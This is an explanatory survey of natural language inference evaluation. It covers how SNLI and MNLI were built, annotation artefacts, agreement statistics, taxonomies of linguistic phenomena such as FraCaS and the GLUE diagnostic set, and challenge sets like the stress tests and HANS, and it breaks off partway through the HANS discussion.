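# Linguistic capability taxonomies for testing natural language inference models

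## What is natural language inference, and why sort its examples by capability?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of judging whether one short text, the hypothesis, is true, assuming that another, the premise, is true. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely correct given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" otherwise. Researchers also call the task recognising textual entailment and have long used it to test how well computer systems handle meaning.

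Take the premise "A woman is repairing a bicycle outside her house", with three hypotheses:

- Entailment: "A woman is outdoors."
- Neutral: "A woman is repairing her bicycle to ride it to work."
- Contradiction: "A woman is sleeping."

Natural language inference relies on how an ordinary reader would understand the sentences, which is a looser standard than strict logic. Logically, one woman could be repairing a bicycle while another sleeps, so the two sentences contradict each other only because a reader assumes they describe the same woman at the same moment.

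The correct label for some pairs depends on the word "not". For others, it depends on "every" or "if", or on knowing which country a city is in. Researchers use the word "phenomena" for features of language or reasoning that can affect the correct label, and a taxonomy is an organised set of categories for them. Researchers sort examples this way to find out which capabilities a model has. For instance, a model may do well on NLI overall but fail to draw correct inferences from negated sentences.

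### Two datasets and how people wrote them

Most work on NLI models since 2015 relies on two large collections. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced one of them, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has about 570,000 pairs. Its premises are photo captions. About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, read the captions without seeing the photos. For each caption, a worker wrote three new ones: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. They were told to use only the caption and "what you know about the world".

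The photographs helped resolve an ambiguity in earlier datasets about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same event, but otherwise the pair is neutral. Always assuming a single event would be absurd, because a sentence about a Supreme Court appointment would then contradict one about somebody's lunch. Because each pair was based on a single photo, workers could mostly assume that both sentences referred to the same people and events.

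Captions describe visible scenes, though, so time, belief and obligation hardly matter in them. To cover a wider range of text, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI, usually MNLI). The premises of its 433,000 pairs come from ten genres, including government documents, travel guides, fiction and telephone calls, and workers wrote the hypotheses following much the same three-part instruction. The training data and the "matched" test set cover five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five.

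For both datasets, four more workers labelled each test pair, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the "gold" label used to score models. Nearly every pair got a gold label, but all five workers agreed on only about 58% of pairs.

### Fine-tuned and prompted models

Researchers commonly get an NLI label from a language model in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, they train a pretrained model further on labeled examples of one task, here hundreds of thousands of SNLI or MNLI pairs. In prompting, they skip this extra training and give the model an instruction in plain words, the premise and the hypothesis, and perhaps a few solved examples, and the model replies with a label.

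Fine-tuned models have generally scored higher than prompted ones on these two datasets. Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, tested both kinds on the same validation examples. RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned model with 355 million parameters, reached 93.1% on SNLI and 90.6% on MNLI. GPT-4o-mini, prompted with a one-line instruction and no solved examples, reached 87.9% and 82.6%. Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, prompted five open-weight models of three to nine billion parameters on MNLI. The models' best results ranged from 50.4% for Llama 3.2 3B to 80.9% for Gemma 2 9B, compared with published scores of 91–92% for the best fine-tuned models. All of these prompted models are small, and by late 2026 they are old, so the figures are weak evidence of what the strongest current systems can do.

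The comparison is also uneven. A fine-tuned model was trained on many hypotheses written by the same pool of workers, so it can learn their habits, including where they tended to draw the line between neutral and contradiction, and some of its lead may come from this. A prompted model's score depends on the prompt. Dikaios and colleagues found that when the prompt included a single solved example, the label of that example significantly changed the MNLI results of four of their five models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama and Mistral models that had no instruction training. The models did poorly on most NLI datasets without solved examples but improved sharply with just one.

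### What a classifier can guess without the premise

A model's accuracy is an average over all the pairs in the test set. If 200 of 10,000 pairs depend on conditionals, a model that gets all of them wrong can still score 98%. That alone is a good reason to break accuracy down by capability. A larger problem is that a model can choose many correct labels without doing any inference.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, showed this with what is now called a hypothesis-only test. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and two-word sequences, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Without the premise there is nothing to infer from, so if the hypotheses contained no clues to their labels, the classifier should score about the same as always guessing the most common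 label. That baseline is 34.3% on SNLI and about 35% on MNLI. The classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on the two MNLI test sets.

The clues are annotation artefacts, regularities left in a dataset by the way people wrote its examples. Workers who have to quickly write three sentences fall back on routines. For entailment, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or dropped words from the premise. For neutral, they added a purpose or a modifier, and for contradiction, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said the people in the photo were sleeping. Length is also a clue, since neutral hypotheses in SNLI tend to be long and entailed ones short. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the sample answers in SNLI's own instructions. For a premise about two dogs running through a field, the entailed sample mentions "animals outdoors" and the neutral one has puppies running "to catch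 a stick". The bicycle example above has the same flaw, because "outdoors", "to ride it to work" and "sleeping" point to the right labels even without the premise.

These figures are lower bounds, because a better classifier finds more clues. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, repeated the test with T5-XXL, a much larger model, and got 70.9% on SNLI and 64.2% on MNLI. The figure was 52.6% on the dataset from *Adversarial NLI* (2019), whose examples people wrote to try to fool a model. Having language models write the examples has not helped. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models almost exactly the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and a hypothesis-only classifier scored 86–96% on the models' examples, against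 72% on the human-written originals.

A hypothesis-only score describes a dataset, so it does not establish that a model which sees both texts relies on the same clues. To investigate this, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an "easy" part, which their premise-blind classifier got right, and a "hard" part, which it got wrong. DIIN, a leading model of the time, scored 77.0% on the full matched MNLI test set, but 87.6% on the easy part and 64.1% on the hard part. The gap suggests heavy reliance on artefacts, though a model may still use the premise on an easy example. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) therefore adds a control that replaces the premises with ones that carry no information and measures how much better the model still does on the easy part.

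Researchers also can't just delete the easy examples. A model should learn that "animal" is more general than "dog". And if researchers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, so it becomes a clue to those labels instead.

A model's recorded errors can also be misleading. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI examples on which Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their study, was marked wrong, and they found some room for interpretation in every one. So artefacts can raise an accuracy figure and disputed labels can lower it, and we can't tell from the figure alone how large either effect is.

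### What a category can record

Sorting examples into categories is an attempt to learn more from the same test. Each of the invented pairs below depends on a different phenomenon.

| Phenomenon | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The museum did not open on Monday. | The museum opened on Monday. | Contradiction |
| Quantifier | All of the windows in the hall are broken. | The largest window in the hall is broken. | Entailment |
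| Conditional | If the ferry is late, Omar will miss the wedding. | Omar will miss the wedding. | Neutral |
| Presupposition (something a sentence takes for granted) | Lena's brother did not come to dinner. | Lena has a brother. | Entailment |
| Ellipsis (words left out for the reader to supply) | Priya ordered the soup, and Tom did too. | Tom ordered the soup. | Entailment |
| World knowledge | The conference took place in Nairobi. | The conference took place in Europe. | Contradiction |

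The pairs that belong under "negation" depend on whether the category is meant to record that negation is present in the text, that a reader needs it to reach the label, or that a particular heuristic would fail on the example. A heuristic here is a fallible rule that maps a shallow cue to a label. A shallow cue is a surface feature that often accompanies a label without determining it. One well-known heuristic is "if the text contains 'not', answer contradiction". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, point out that a model could easily learn it because "not" appears so often in the contradictions of the standard training sets.

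The pair about Lena's brother contains "not", so a search for negation words would file it under negation. But the inference does not depend on the negation, because Lena would still have a brother if "not" were removed. In *TaxiNLI* (Joshi, Aditya and colleagues, 2020), annotators sorted some 10,000 MNLI pairs by the reasoning they require. *TaxiNLI* would leave this pair out of the negation category, because it counts a trigger word only if the inference depends on understanding that word. The "not" heuristic gives the wrong label for this pair.

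In the museum pair, negation is both present and necessary, but the heuristic also gives the right answer. A model that relied only on that heuristic to handle negation would get a perfect score on a category made up of such pairs. Changing the hypothesis to "The museum stayed shut on Monday" makes the label entailment. Negation is still necessary, but the heuristic now gives the wrong answer, so a correct answer is better evidence that the model has handled the negation.

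"Accuracy on negation" can therefore mean quite different things in two papers. The difference matters because models can do well on an ordinary test set but very badly on examples chosen to defeat a heuristic. McCoy and colleagues found this in models trained on MNLI, whose accuracy fell to near zero in many cases where relying on word overlap between premise and hypothesis gives the wrong label.

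### Agreement beyond chance

A program can search for the word "not" or check whether a simple heuristic gives the right label. But deciding whether a reader needs to understand negation to reach the label takes judgement, and people differ. Before relying on categories that depend on such judgements, researchers have two or more people sort the same examples independently and measure how often they agree.

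The raw percentage is a poor guide, because people who answered at random would agree some of the time. Carletta made this case to computational linguists in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996) and recommended a statistic from content analysis, kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce.

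Suppose two annotators judge whether the label of each of 100 pairs depends on a conditional. Each says yes to 10 pairs, but they both say yes to only 4. Both say no to 84. They agree on 88 pairs, so observed agreement is high, at 0.88. But by chance they would both say yes 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of the time and both say no 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the time, so expected agreement is 0.82. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33.

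The same raw agreement can yield a much higher kappa when no single answer is so common. In *WordNet-feelings* (2018), a project that sorted English words for feelings, two annotators placed 100 items in six categories, with an observed agreement of 0.878 and a kappa of 0.687. Kappa tends to be lower for rare categories, and many linguistic phenomena are rare in ordinary text. No fixed threshold separates good agreement from bad, though many papers use a scale on which 0.21–0.40 is "fair" and 0.61–0.80 is "substantial".

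Kappa applies to the three NLI labels as well as to categories. For SNLI, Bowman and colleagues used a version of the statistic for more than two annotators and report 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. The low figure for neutral is unsurprising because, as *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out, the label covers pairs on unrelated topics, pairs whose hypothesis is more specific than the premise, and pairs where something about the context, and not the literal meaning, blocks the inference.

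## Where did the categories come from?

Before *TaxiNLI* appeared in 2020, researchers had drawn up categories in three main ways. Some took them from semantic theory and wrote examples to fit. Others read existing premise-hypothesis pairs and recorded what a person has to know or work out to label them. A third group took datasets that had already been annotated for another purpose and converted them into premise-hypothesis pairs. The method largely determines which phenomena get a category and how many examples each category has.

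### FraCaS

FraCaS was a mid-1990s project in which five European institutions compared formal theories of meaning. Cooper, Crouch and colleagues (1996), in *Using the Framework*, argued that drawing inferences is central to understanding language, so the best way to test a system's grasp of meaning is to give it a text and ask whether a claim follows from it. They wanted the test to include claims that don't follow, because people recognise those too and a test of only valid inferences would be open to cheating. There were few systems to test, and by their own account no commercial application of the time had a substantial semantic component.

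The FraCaS problem set has 346 problems in nine sections. Each has one or more premises, a question and usually an answer. MacCartney later turned the questions into declarative hypotheses in *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, which gives the problems the same form as modern NLI pairs.

| Section | Problems | What the problems turn on |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 | "every", "some", "no", "few", "at most ten" |
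| Time | 75 | tenses, "before" and "after", "in" and "for" |
| Ellipsis | 55 | words left out for the reader to supply |
| Plurals | 33 | whether a claim about a group holds for each member |
| Comparatives | 31 | comparisons and measurements |
| Anaphora | 28 | what pronouns refer to |
| Adjectives | 23 | opposites, and words like "large" that depend on what is being compared |
| Attitudes | 13 | reports of what people know, believe or see |
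| Verbs | 8 | finished and unfinished actions, joint and separate ones |

Problem 22 has the premise "No delegate finished the report on time" and the hypothesis "No delegate finished the report". The people who finished on time are a subset of the people who finished. The premise excludes delegates only from that subset, so a delegate could still have finished late. The answer is "don't know", which corresponds to neutral.

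Problem 23 is almost the same but uses "some". If some delegates finished the survey on time, some delegates finished the survey, so the label is entailment. Semanticists call "some" upward monotone, meaning that the sentence stays true when a more general description replaces a more specific one. "No" is downward monotone, so the sentence is only sure to stay true when the new description is more specific. Problem 38 tests this with the premise that no delegate finished the report. It follows that none finished it on time, so the hypothesis "Some delegate finished the report on time" is a contradiction.

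Crowd workers often wrote entailed hypotheses by dropping words from the premise, so a model could learn to answer "entailment" whenever words have been dropped. This heuristic gets FraCaS problem 23 right but problem 22 wrong. The main strength of FraCaS is its sets of near-identical problems with different answers.

Cooper and colleagues said that FraCaS omits the great majority of inference patterns. It also deliberately limits the use of outside knowledge. Solvers may normally use only the premises, so when a problem needs a fact about the world, that fact is included as a premise, such as "All people who are from Portugal are from southern Europe." The examples are invented, and the sections vary so much in size that one mistake in the verbs section lowers the score there by 12.5 percentage points. Some answers don't fit the three labels. For example, if few great tenors are poor, the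 answer to whether there are great tenors who are poor is "Not many". MacCartney counted 41 such answers and had to use his own judgement to convert them. Specialists wrote every problem, so the set is far too small to train a neural model on.

### The GLUE diagnostic set

Two decades later, *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) adapted the FraCaS categories for neural models. GLUE is a benchmark of nine English language-understanding tasks, released with a separate set of NLI examples for analysing errors. This set has 33 fine-grained categories in four broad groups.

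| Group | Fine categories | Some of them |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical semantics (word meaning) | 7 | more and less general words, negative prefixes, names |
| Predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom) | 12 | active and passive, pronouns, ellipsis, relative clauses |
| Logic | 12 | negation, double negation, conditionals, "every" and "some", numbers, time, monotonicity |
| Knowledge | 2 | common sense, world knowledge |

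To write an example, they chose a target phenomenon and searched news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia or academic papers for a real sentence that could easily be made to show it. They then edited the sentence in two ways to make a pair, keeping most of the words the same. They labelled each pair twice, with each sentence in turn as the premise, which gave 1,100 examples. One pair consists of "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and "I have never seen a hummingbird". With the first sentence as the premise, the label is neutral, since the speaker may have seen hummingbirds in flight. With the second as the premise, the label is entailment. They tagged this pair for both quantifiers and double negation.

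Wang and colleagues score the set with a correlation coefficient because the labels are unbalanced: 42% of examples are entailment, 35% neutral and 23% contradiction. A model that always answered "entailment" would have an accuracy of 42% without reading anything. The coefficient, R3, extends to three labels an older statistic called the Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for uninformed guessing:

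R3 = (c × s − Σ pₖtₖ) / √((s² − Σ pₖ²)(s² − Σ tₖ²))

Here s is the number of examples and c is the number the model gets right. For each label k, tₖ is the number of examples with that correct label and pₖ is the number of times the model chose it. As with kappa, the numerator compares the model's correct answers with the number expected by chance, given how often the model uses each label. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 examples right, and answers entailment 60 times, neutral 25 times and contradiction 15 times. With labels in the proportions above, chance would give about 37 correct answers, and R3 is 0.38. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 0 by convention.

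Six language-processing researchers labelled 100 of the examples, with a kappa of 0.73 and an average R3 of 0.80. In the team's hypothesis-only test, classifiers trained on the hypotheses of SNLI and MNLI scored only 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, so the artefacts of those two datasets do not help here. The test can't detect artefacts peculiar to the diagnostic set or cues that involve both sentences.

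Some cues remained. The best model that Wang and colleagues tested scored only 28 overall but 85 on universal quantification (R3 multiplied by 100). When they read the examples, they found that relying on words such as "all" was often enough to answer correctly. On downward monotone examples, models tended to treat deleted words as a sign of entailment in the wrong direction, an easy mistake to make on problem 22 in FraCaS.

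This is one reason not to compare a model's scores across categories. Wang and colleagues warn against it because they picked the examples by hand, and some categories may have easier examples than others. They recommend comparing different models on the same category. Even these comparisons rest on few examples, since 1,100 spread over 33 categories average about 33 each, or somewhat more because an example can have several tags.

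### Newer models on the diagnostic set

Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez (2025), in *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference*, tested six small and mid-sized open models on a version of the set that merges neutral and contradiction into "not entailment". They give detailed figures for two of them, Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Medium, and for Vega v2, a model that led the leaderboard on another entailment task. The last two columns below are calculated from their reported accuracy and F-scores. An F-score measures how well a model does on one label.

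| Model | Accuracy | Pairs answered "entailment" | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not entailment" | 58.3% | 0% | 0 |
| Vega v2 | 43.3% | about 89% | about 0 |
| Llama 3.2 | 60.0% | about 71% | about 0.30 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 76.8% | about 60% | about 0.59 |

Llama 3.2 is hardly more accurate than a fixed answer, but the correlation shows that it does pick up something. All three models answer "entailment" much more often than the correct 42% of the time. The two sentences in each pair share most of their words by design, so models that take shared words as a sign of entailment would produce this pattern. A general leaning towards "entailment" would produce it too, and the totals can't distinguish between the two explanations.

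The paper's main proposal is to give models extra information from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, about how the words in the two sentences are related. A decision tree then combines the model's answers to several prompts. This raised Llama 3.2 to 63.5% and Phi-3 Medium to 77.9%.

We can't infer much from these results about the best systems of late 2026, because the language models date from 2024 and all six ran on a server with a single consumer graphics card. The two-label scores also can't be compared with the human score of 0.80, which is for three labels. Most importantly for a diagnostic set, Torres-Moreno and Hermosillo-Valadez report no scores by category, so we can't tell whether Phi-3 Medium's advantage comes from logic, sentence structure or knowledge.

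### Working backwards from existing pairs

FraCaS and GLUE both start with phenomena that linguists already find interesting. Another option is to take pairs that nobody wrote with a category in mind and work out which capabilities they require. Around 2010, the obvious source of such pairs was the Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions whose pairs came largely from news and Wikipedia.

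Sammons, Vydiswaran and Roth (2010), in *Ask Not What Textual Entailment Can Do for You*, argued that one label per pair was not enough to evaluate the competing systems, because a system that handled one step of an inference well but failed at another got no credit for the first. They proposed a scheme for marking the inference phenomena in each pair, based on what successful systems did. After a pilot study, they concluded that such annotation was feasible and immediately useful.

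LoBue and Yates (2011), in *Types of Common-Sense Knowledge Needed for Recognizing Textual Entailment*, used the same method but focused on world knowledge. They kept 108 of the 600 pairs in the fifth challenge's data, dropping those labelled "unknown" and those a reader could settle mostly through grammar, synonyms, more general words or working out what a pronoun refers to. For each remaining pair, one of the two authors wrote a step-by-step proof. In one pair, the text mentions a woman who gave birth to octuplets and has six other children, and the hypothesis is that she has 14 children. The proof needs the definition of "octuplets" and the sum 8 + 6 = 14.

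The proofs took more than three months and contained 221 statements of background knowledge, which the authors sorted into 20 categories. Five undergraduates with no background in language processing then independently assigned the statements to the categories. Here are eight of the 20.

| Category | Example | Share of statements | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | Sydney is in Australia. | 16.5% | 0.93 |
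| Functionality | A person has only one father. | 8.7% | 0.66 |
| Definitions | A "seat" holds one person. | 7.8% | 0.63 |
| Preconditions | A naturalised citizen was not born in the country. | 7.1% | 0.78 |
| Support or opposition | Someone who founds a thing supports it. | 6.6% | 0.68 |
| Arithmetic | 115 passengers and 6 crew make 121 people. | 6.1% | 0.97 |
| Prominent relationship | A painter linked to a painting probably painted it. | 3.8% | 0.15 |
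| Argument types | Those who adopt children are people. | 3.1% | 0.18 |

Overall kappa was 0.68, which is good for 20 categories and untrained annotators. Agreement was best on categories defined by subject matter, such as geography and arithmetic, and worst on several defined by the logical form of a statement. For example, "Painters paint paintings" and "People adopt children" look alike, but LoBue and Yates meant the first to fill in an unstated relationship and the second to say what kind of thing can adopt. They attribute the low figures to unclear wording and too little training, which may be right, though they didn't test it.

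This approach is useful because it can reveal kinds of knowledge nobody was looking for. Only about 40% of the statements belonged to kinds that researchers were already collecting, such as geography or cause and effect. GLUE later grouped all of these kinds of knowledge into two categories. The frequencies should be interpreted carefully, however. "Canberra is part of Australia" could count as geography or as a statement about parts, and the authors decided in advance that geography would take precedence, which inflates its share. Another person might also have proved the same hypothesis from different facts. And because the study left out the "unknown" pairs, it doesn't cover what a reader needs to know to judge a pair neutral.

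Reading pairs this closely is slow. For the later paper *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2022), an expert with ten years of linguistic training spent several hundred hours tagging 3,200 pairs. The tagging could not be automated because a tag applied only where a person needs the phenomenon to reach the label. A second expert spent about 35 hours on 300 pairs, or seven minutes per pair. At that rate, tagging all 433,000 pairs in MNLI would take around 50,000 hours.

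### Converting annotations that already exist

Linguists and language-processing researchers had already spent years annotating text for other purposes, marking, for example, which noun a pronoun refers to or whether an event happened. In *Inference is Everything*, White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) proposed turning these annotations into NLI pairs automatically, which they called recasting. The original sentence becomes the premise, a program builds the hypothesis, and the existing annotation supplies the label.

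They recast three datasets. In one, annotators had read sentences such as "The antibody killed the virus" and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that the antibody caused the killing. The program turns that question into the hypothesis "The antibody caused the killing to happen" and labels it entailed if the rating was 4 or 5. Another dataset was about paraphrase, and its hypotheses replaced one word of the premise, for example "work" with "labor". The third was about pronouns. The program turns "The bird ate the pie and it died" into two hypotheses, one in which the bird died and one in which the pie did.

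This yielded 312,873 pairs, nearly a thousand times the number of problems in FraCaS. But almost all came from the first two datasets, and the pronoun data supplied only 3,661. White and colleagues checked 100 random pairs from each dataset and found the label correct in 98% of the pronoun pairs, 94% of the cause-and-effect pairs and 85% of the paraphrases, compared with 91% for SNLI. In the paraphrase data, only 77% of the hypotheses were grammatical. Ungrammatical hypotheses were more often labeled "not entailed", so a model could use bad grammar as a clue. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) likewise considers these pairs of limited use for testing paraphrase.

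Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018), in *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, extended the method to 13 datasets and 570,459 pairs, known as the Diverse NLI Collection. It covers seven phenomena:

- whether an event happened
- types of named entity, such as person or location
- pronouns and gender
- inferences that depend on a verb and its grammatical setting
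- puns
- relations between entities, such as where someone was born
- positive or negative sentiment

Such distinctions can be subtle, as in the verb category. "Jo didn't remember that she ate" presupposes that Jo ate, whereas "Jo didn't remember to eat" means that she didn't.

Recasting takes less work than annotating from scratch because it reuses existing annotations, but it still takes some. For the relations data, Poliak and colleagues had to write 354 templates by hand and have people check the resulting pairs. The categories also depend on what earlier researchers chose to annotate. Neither collection has a category for conditionals, quantifiers or ellipsis. More than half of the Diverse NLI Collection concerns named entities, while only 464 pairs concern pronouns and gender. Its two labels, "entailed" and "not entailed", don't separate neutral from contradiction. Some of the categories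 are also odd tests of inference. For example, deciding whether "Kim heard a pun" follows from a sentence that quotes what Kim heard is a matter of recognising wordplay.

Poliak and colleagues hoped that recasting would reduce artefacts, because crowd workers don't write the hypotheses. In their tests, a model given only the hypothesis did no better than chance on the sentiment data but scored 91.5% on named entities. InferSent, a standard model of the time that was given both premise and hypothesis, scored 92.5% on named entities. "Hong Kong" appears 130 times in the training data, always as a location, so a model can label a hypothesis about Hong Kong without the premise. The named-entity score is therefore almost useless as a measure of inference. The event data is more informative, because InferSent scored 83.1% on it and the hypothesis-only model 69.1%.

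Templates make low scores hard to interpret as well. White and colleagues argue that the lack of variety does no harm as long as the examples cover the phenomenon properly. That is reasonable for a model trained on the same templates, but less so for one that has never seen them. Poliak and colleagues trained InferSent on MNLI, where it reached 70.2%, and then tested it on the recast data. It scored 56.0% on puns and 53.0% on named entities, where always choosing one label gives 50%. They suggest that MNLI may not test these capabilities. But crowd workers rarely write hypotheses like "Kim heard a pun", so the model may also have failed because the format was new to it. Further training on the pun data raised its score to 92.5%, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because the training taught the model about both puns and the templates.

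## How does a test set reveal that a model follows a heuristic?

A low score on an unfamiliar template, such as the pun sentences, has several possible explanations. Researchers can narrow them down by first guessing how the model chooses its labels. If the model follows a particular heuristic, it will get some examples wrong in a predictable way. Researchers call a test set built from such examples a challenge set.

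### Changing one word

*Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) takes premises from SNLI's training data and replaces one word or short phrase in each to make a hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" becomes "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction if both sentences describe the same event, as SNLI assumes. The sentences in each pair share almost all their words, so a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment will get the contradictions wrong.

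To test models on familiar words, the test set uses only replacement words that also appear in SNLI's training data. Three crowd workers checked each pair, and 8,193 pairs remained. Estimated human accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set, so people find these pairs easier.

Three neural models that scored 85–88% on SNLI scored 52–66% on the new pairs. The best of them, ESIM, reads each sentence in order and matches up words between the two. It scored 99.7% on synonyms and 96.1% on colours, but 25.4% on countries and 3.3% on planets. Its accuracy rose with the number of training contradictions that contained the same two words, from 40.2% with none to 70.6% with one to four and 98.5% with 100 or more. ESIM seems to have learned separately that red excludes blue and that five excludes seven, without learning anything more general. Its near-perfect score on synonyms isn't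 good evidence of word knowledge either, because word overlap alone gives the right answer there.

A simple rule that looked up the two words in WordNet, a database of how English words are related, scored 85.8%. However, 87% of the pairs in the test set are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would beat the rule and every model in the study. A high score on this set therefore would not by itself show that a model knows what the words mean, though a low score is still informative. Glockner and colleagues advise against using the set as a main test for this reason.

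### Stress tests

In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018), Naik, Ravichander and colleagues chose which errors to test for by reading MNLI pairs that a leading model had misclassified. They attributed 29% of the errors in the matched set to word overlap, 13% to negation words and 12% to missing world knowledge, and could not explain another 26%. They then wrote programs to generate large tests for six kinds of error, grouped into three classes.

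Competence tests require a particular kind of reasoning. For the antonym test, the program replaces a noun or adjective in an MNLI sentence with its opposite, so the original and altered sentences form a contradiction. The number test uses sentences from algebra problems. For example, "Tim has 350 pounds of cement" entails "Tim has less than 750 pounds of cement", and reversing the two sentences makes a neutral pair. To make a contradiction, the program changes the number or puts "more than" or "less than" in front of it.

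Distraction tests take an MNLI pair and add a statement that is always true, so the correct label stays the same. The noise test misspells one word of the hypothesis, for example turning "the" into "teh".

| Test | Class | What the program does | Accuracy of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI pairs | – | – | 64–74% |
| Antonyms | Competence | Replaces a word with its opposite | 6–36% |
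| Numbers | Competence | Changes or qualifies a quantity | 21–31% |
| Word overlap | Distraction | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 47–58% |
| Negation | Distraction | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 40–52% |
| Length mismatch | Distraction | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | 48–64% |
| Spelling | Noise | Misspells a word in the hypothesis | 51–68% |

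These figures are for the matched set, except that the number test has only one version. Random guessing would score 33%.

The kinds of error are more informative than the number of errors. On the antonym test, an average of 86% of the models' errors were wrong predictions of "entailment", which is what reliance on word overlap would produce. On the number test, the best and worst models shared 4,337 errors, 78% of which were also wrong predictions of "entailment".

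The negation test added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis. If models treated "not" as a sign of contradiction, this should have produced more false contradictions. Naik and colleagues found no such increase, but they found more false neutrals. They suggest this happened mainly because the extra words made the hypothesis less similar to the premise. A test designed around one heuristic may therefore mostly detect another.

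A simple model retrained on data that included the "false is not true" pairs learned to ignore only that phrase. Its score on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the added statement was "green is not red".

Nobody writes sentences like these, so models may fail on them only because they are unusual. Annotators handled them fairly well, matching the original labels on 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs. Much later models still had trouble. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored 85.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs but 54.3% after the researchers added statements containing negation words. However, the additions included "and nothing comes from nothing" and a claim that history never changes. Neither is a logical truth, so "neutral" is a defensible answer for some of these pairs.

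### HANS and its three heuristics

McCoy and colleagues generated new sentences for their challenge set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), instead of adding to existing ones. HANS targets three heuristics. A model that follows one of them answers "entailment" when the hypothesis is related to the premise in a certain way.

| Heuristic | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is | MNLI pairs for | MNLI pairs against | Pair it gets wrong |
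|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up of words from the premise, in any order | 2,158 | 261 | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | 1,274 | 72 | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | 1,004 | 58 | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

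The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of the lexical overlap heuristic. This is because a complete grammatical unit in the premise is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run always consists of words from the premise. The 2,158 lexical overlap pairs therefore include the 1,274 subsequence pairs, which include the 1,004 constituent pairs.

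In MNLI's training data, pairs that fit a heuristic outnumber pairs that contradict it by at least eight to one. The 261 pairs that contradict lexical overlap may not stop a model from relying on it. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get these right by learning a second heuristic about negation while keeping the first.

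HANS has 30 templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words. Each heuristic has ten templates, and it gives the right answer for five and the wrong answer for the other five. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs from each template, or 30,000 in all. They made sure that pairs for a broad heuristic did not also fall under a narrower one.

Two further controls rule out easier explanations for success or failure:

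- **Plausibility.** If a hypothesis said that a book read a student, a model could reject it as absurd without looking at the premise. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly, so that either a doctor or a lawyer could have visited the other.
- **Verb frames.** "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer". To see this, a model has to know that a whole clause can follow "believed". Every verb that they used appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training data in each grammatical setting that the pair depends on.

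HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because neutral and contradiction are hard to separate in these pairs. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally assume the actor did not, which suggests contradiction. Models trained on MNLI choose among three labels, so the researchers count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

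The premise "The managers near the scientist resigned" doesn't entail the hypothesis "The scientist resigned". The managers resigned, and "near the scientist" only describes where they were, so the scientist may have stayed. But the subsequence heuristic gives "entailment", because the hypothesis is identical to the last three words of the premise. The constituent heuristic doesn't apply, because "the scientist" belongs grammatically with "near", not "resigned".

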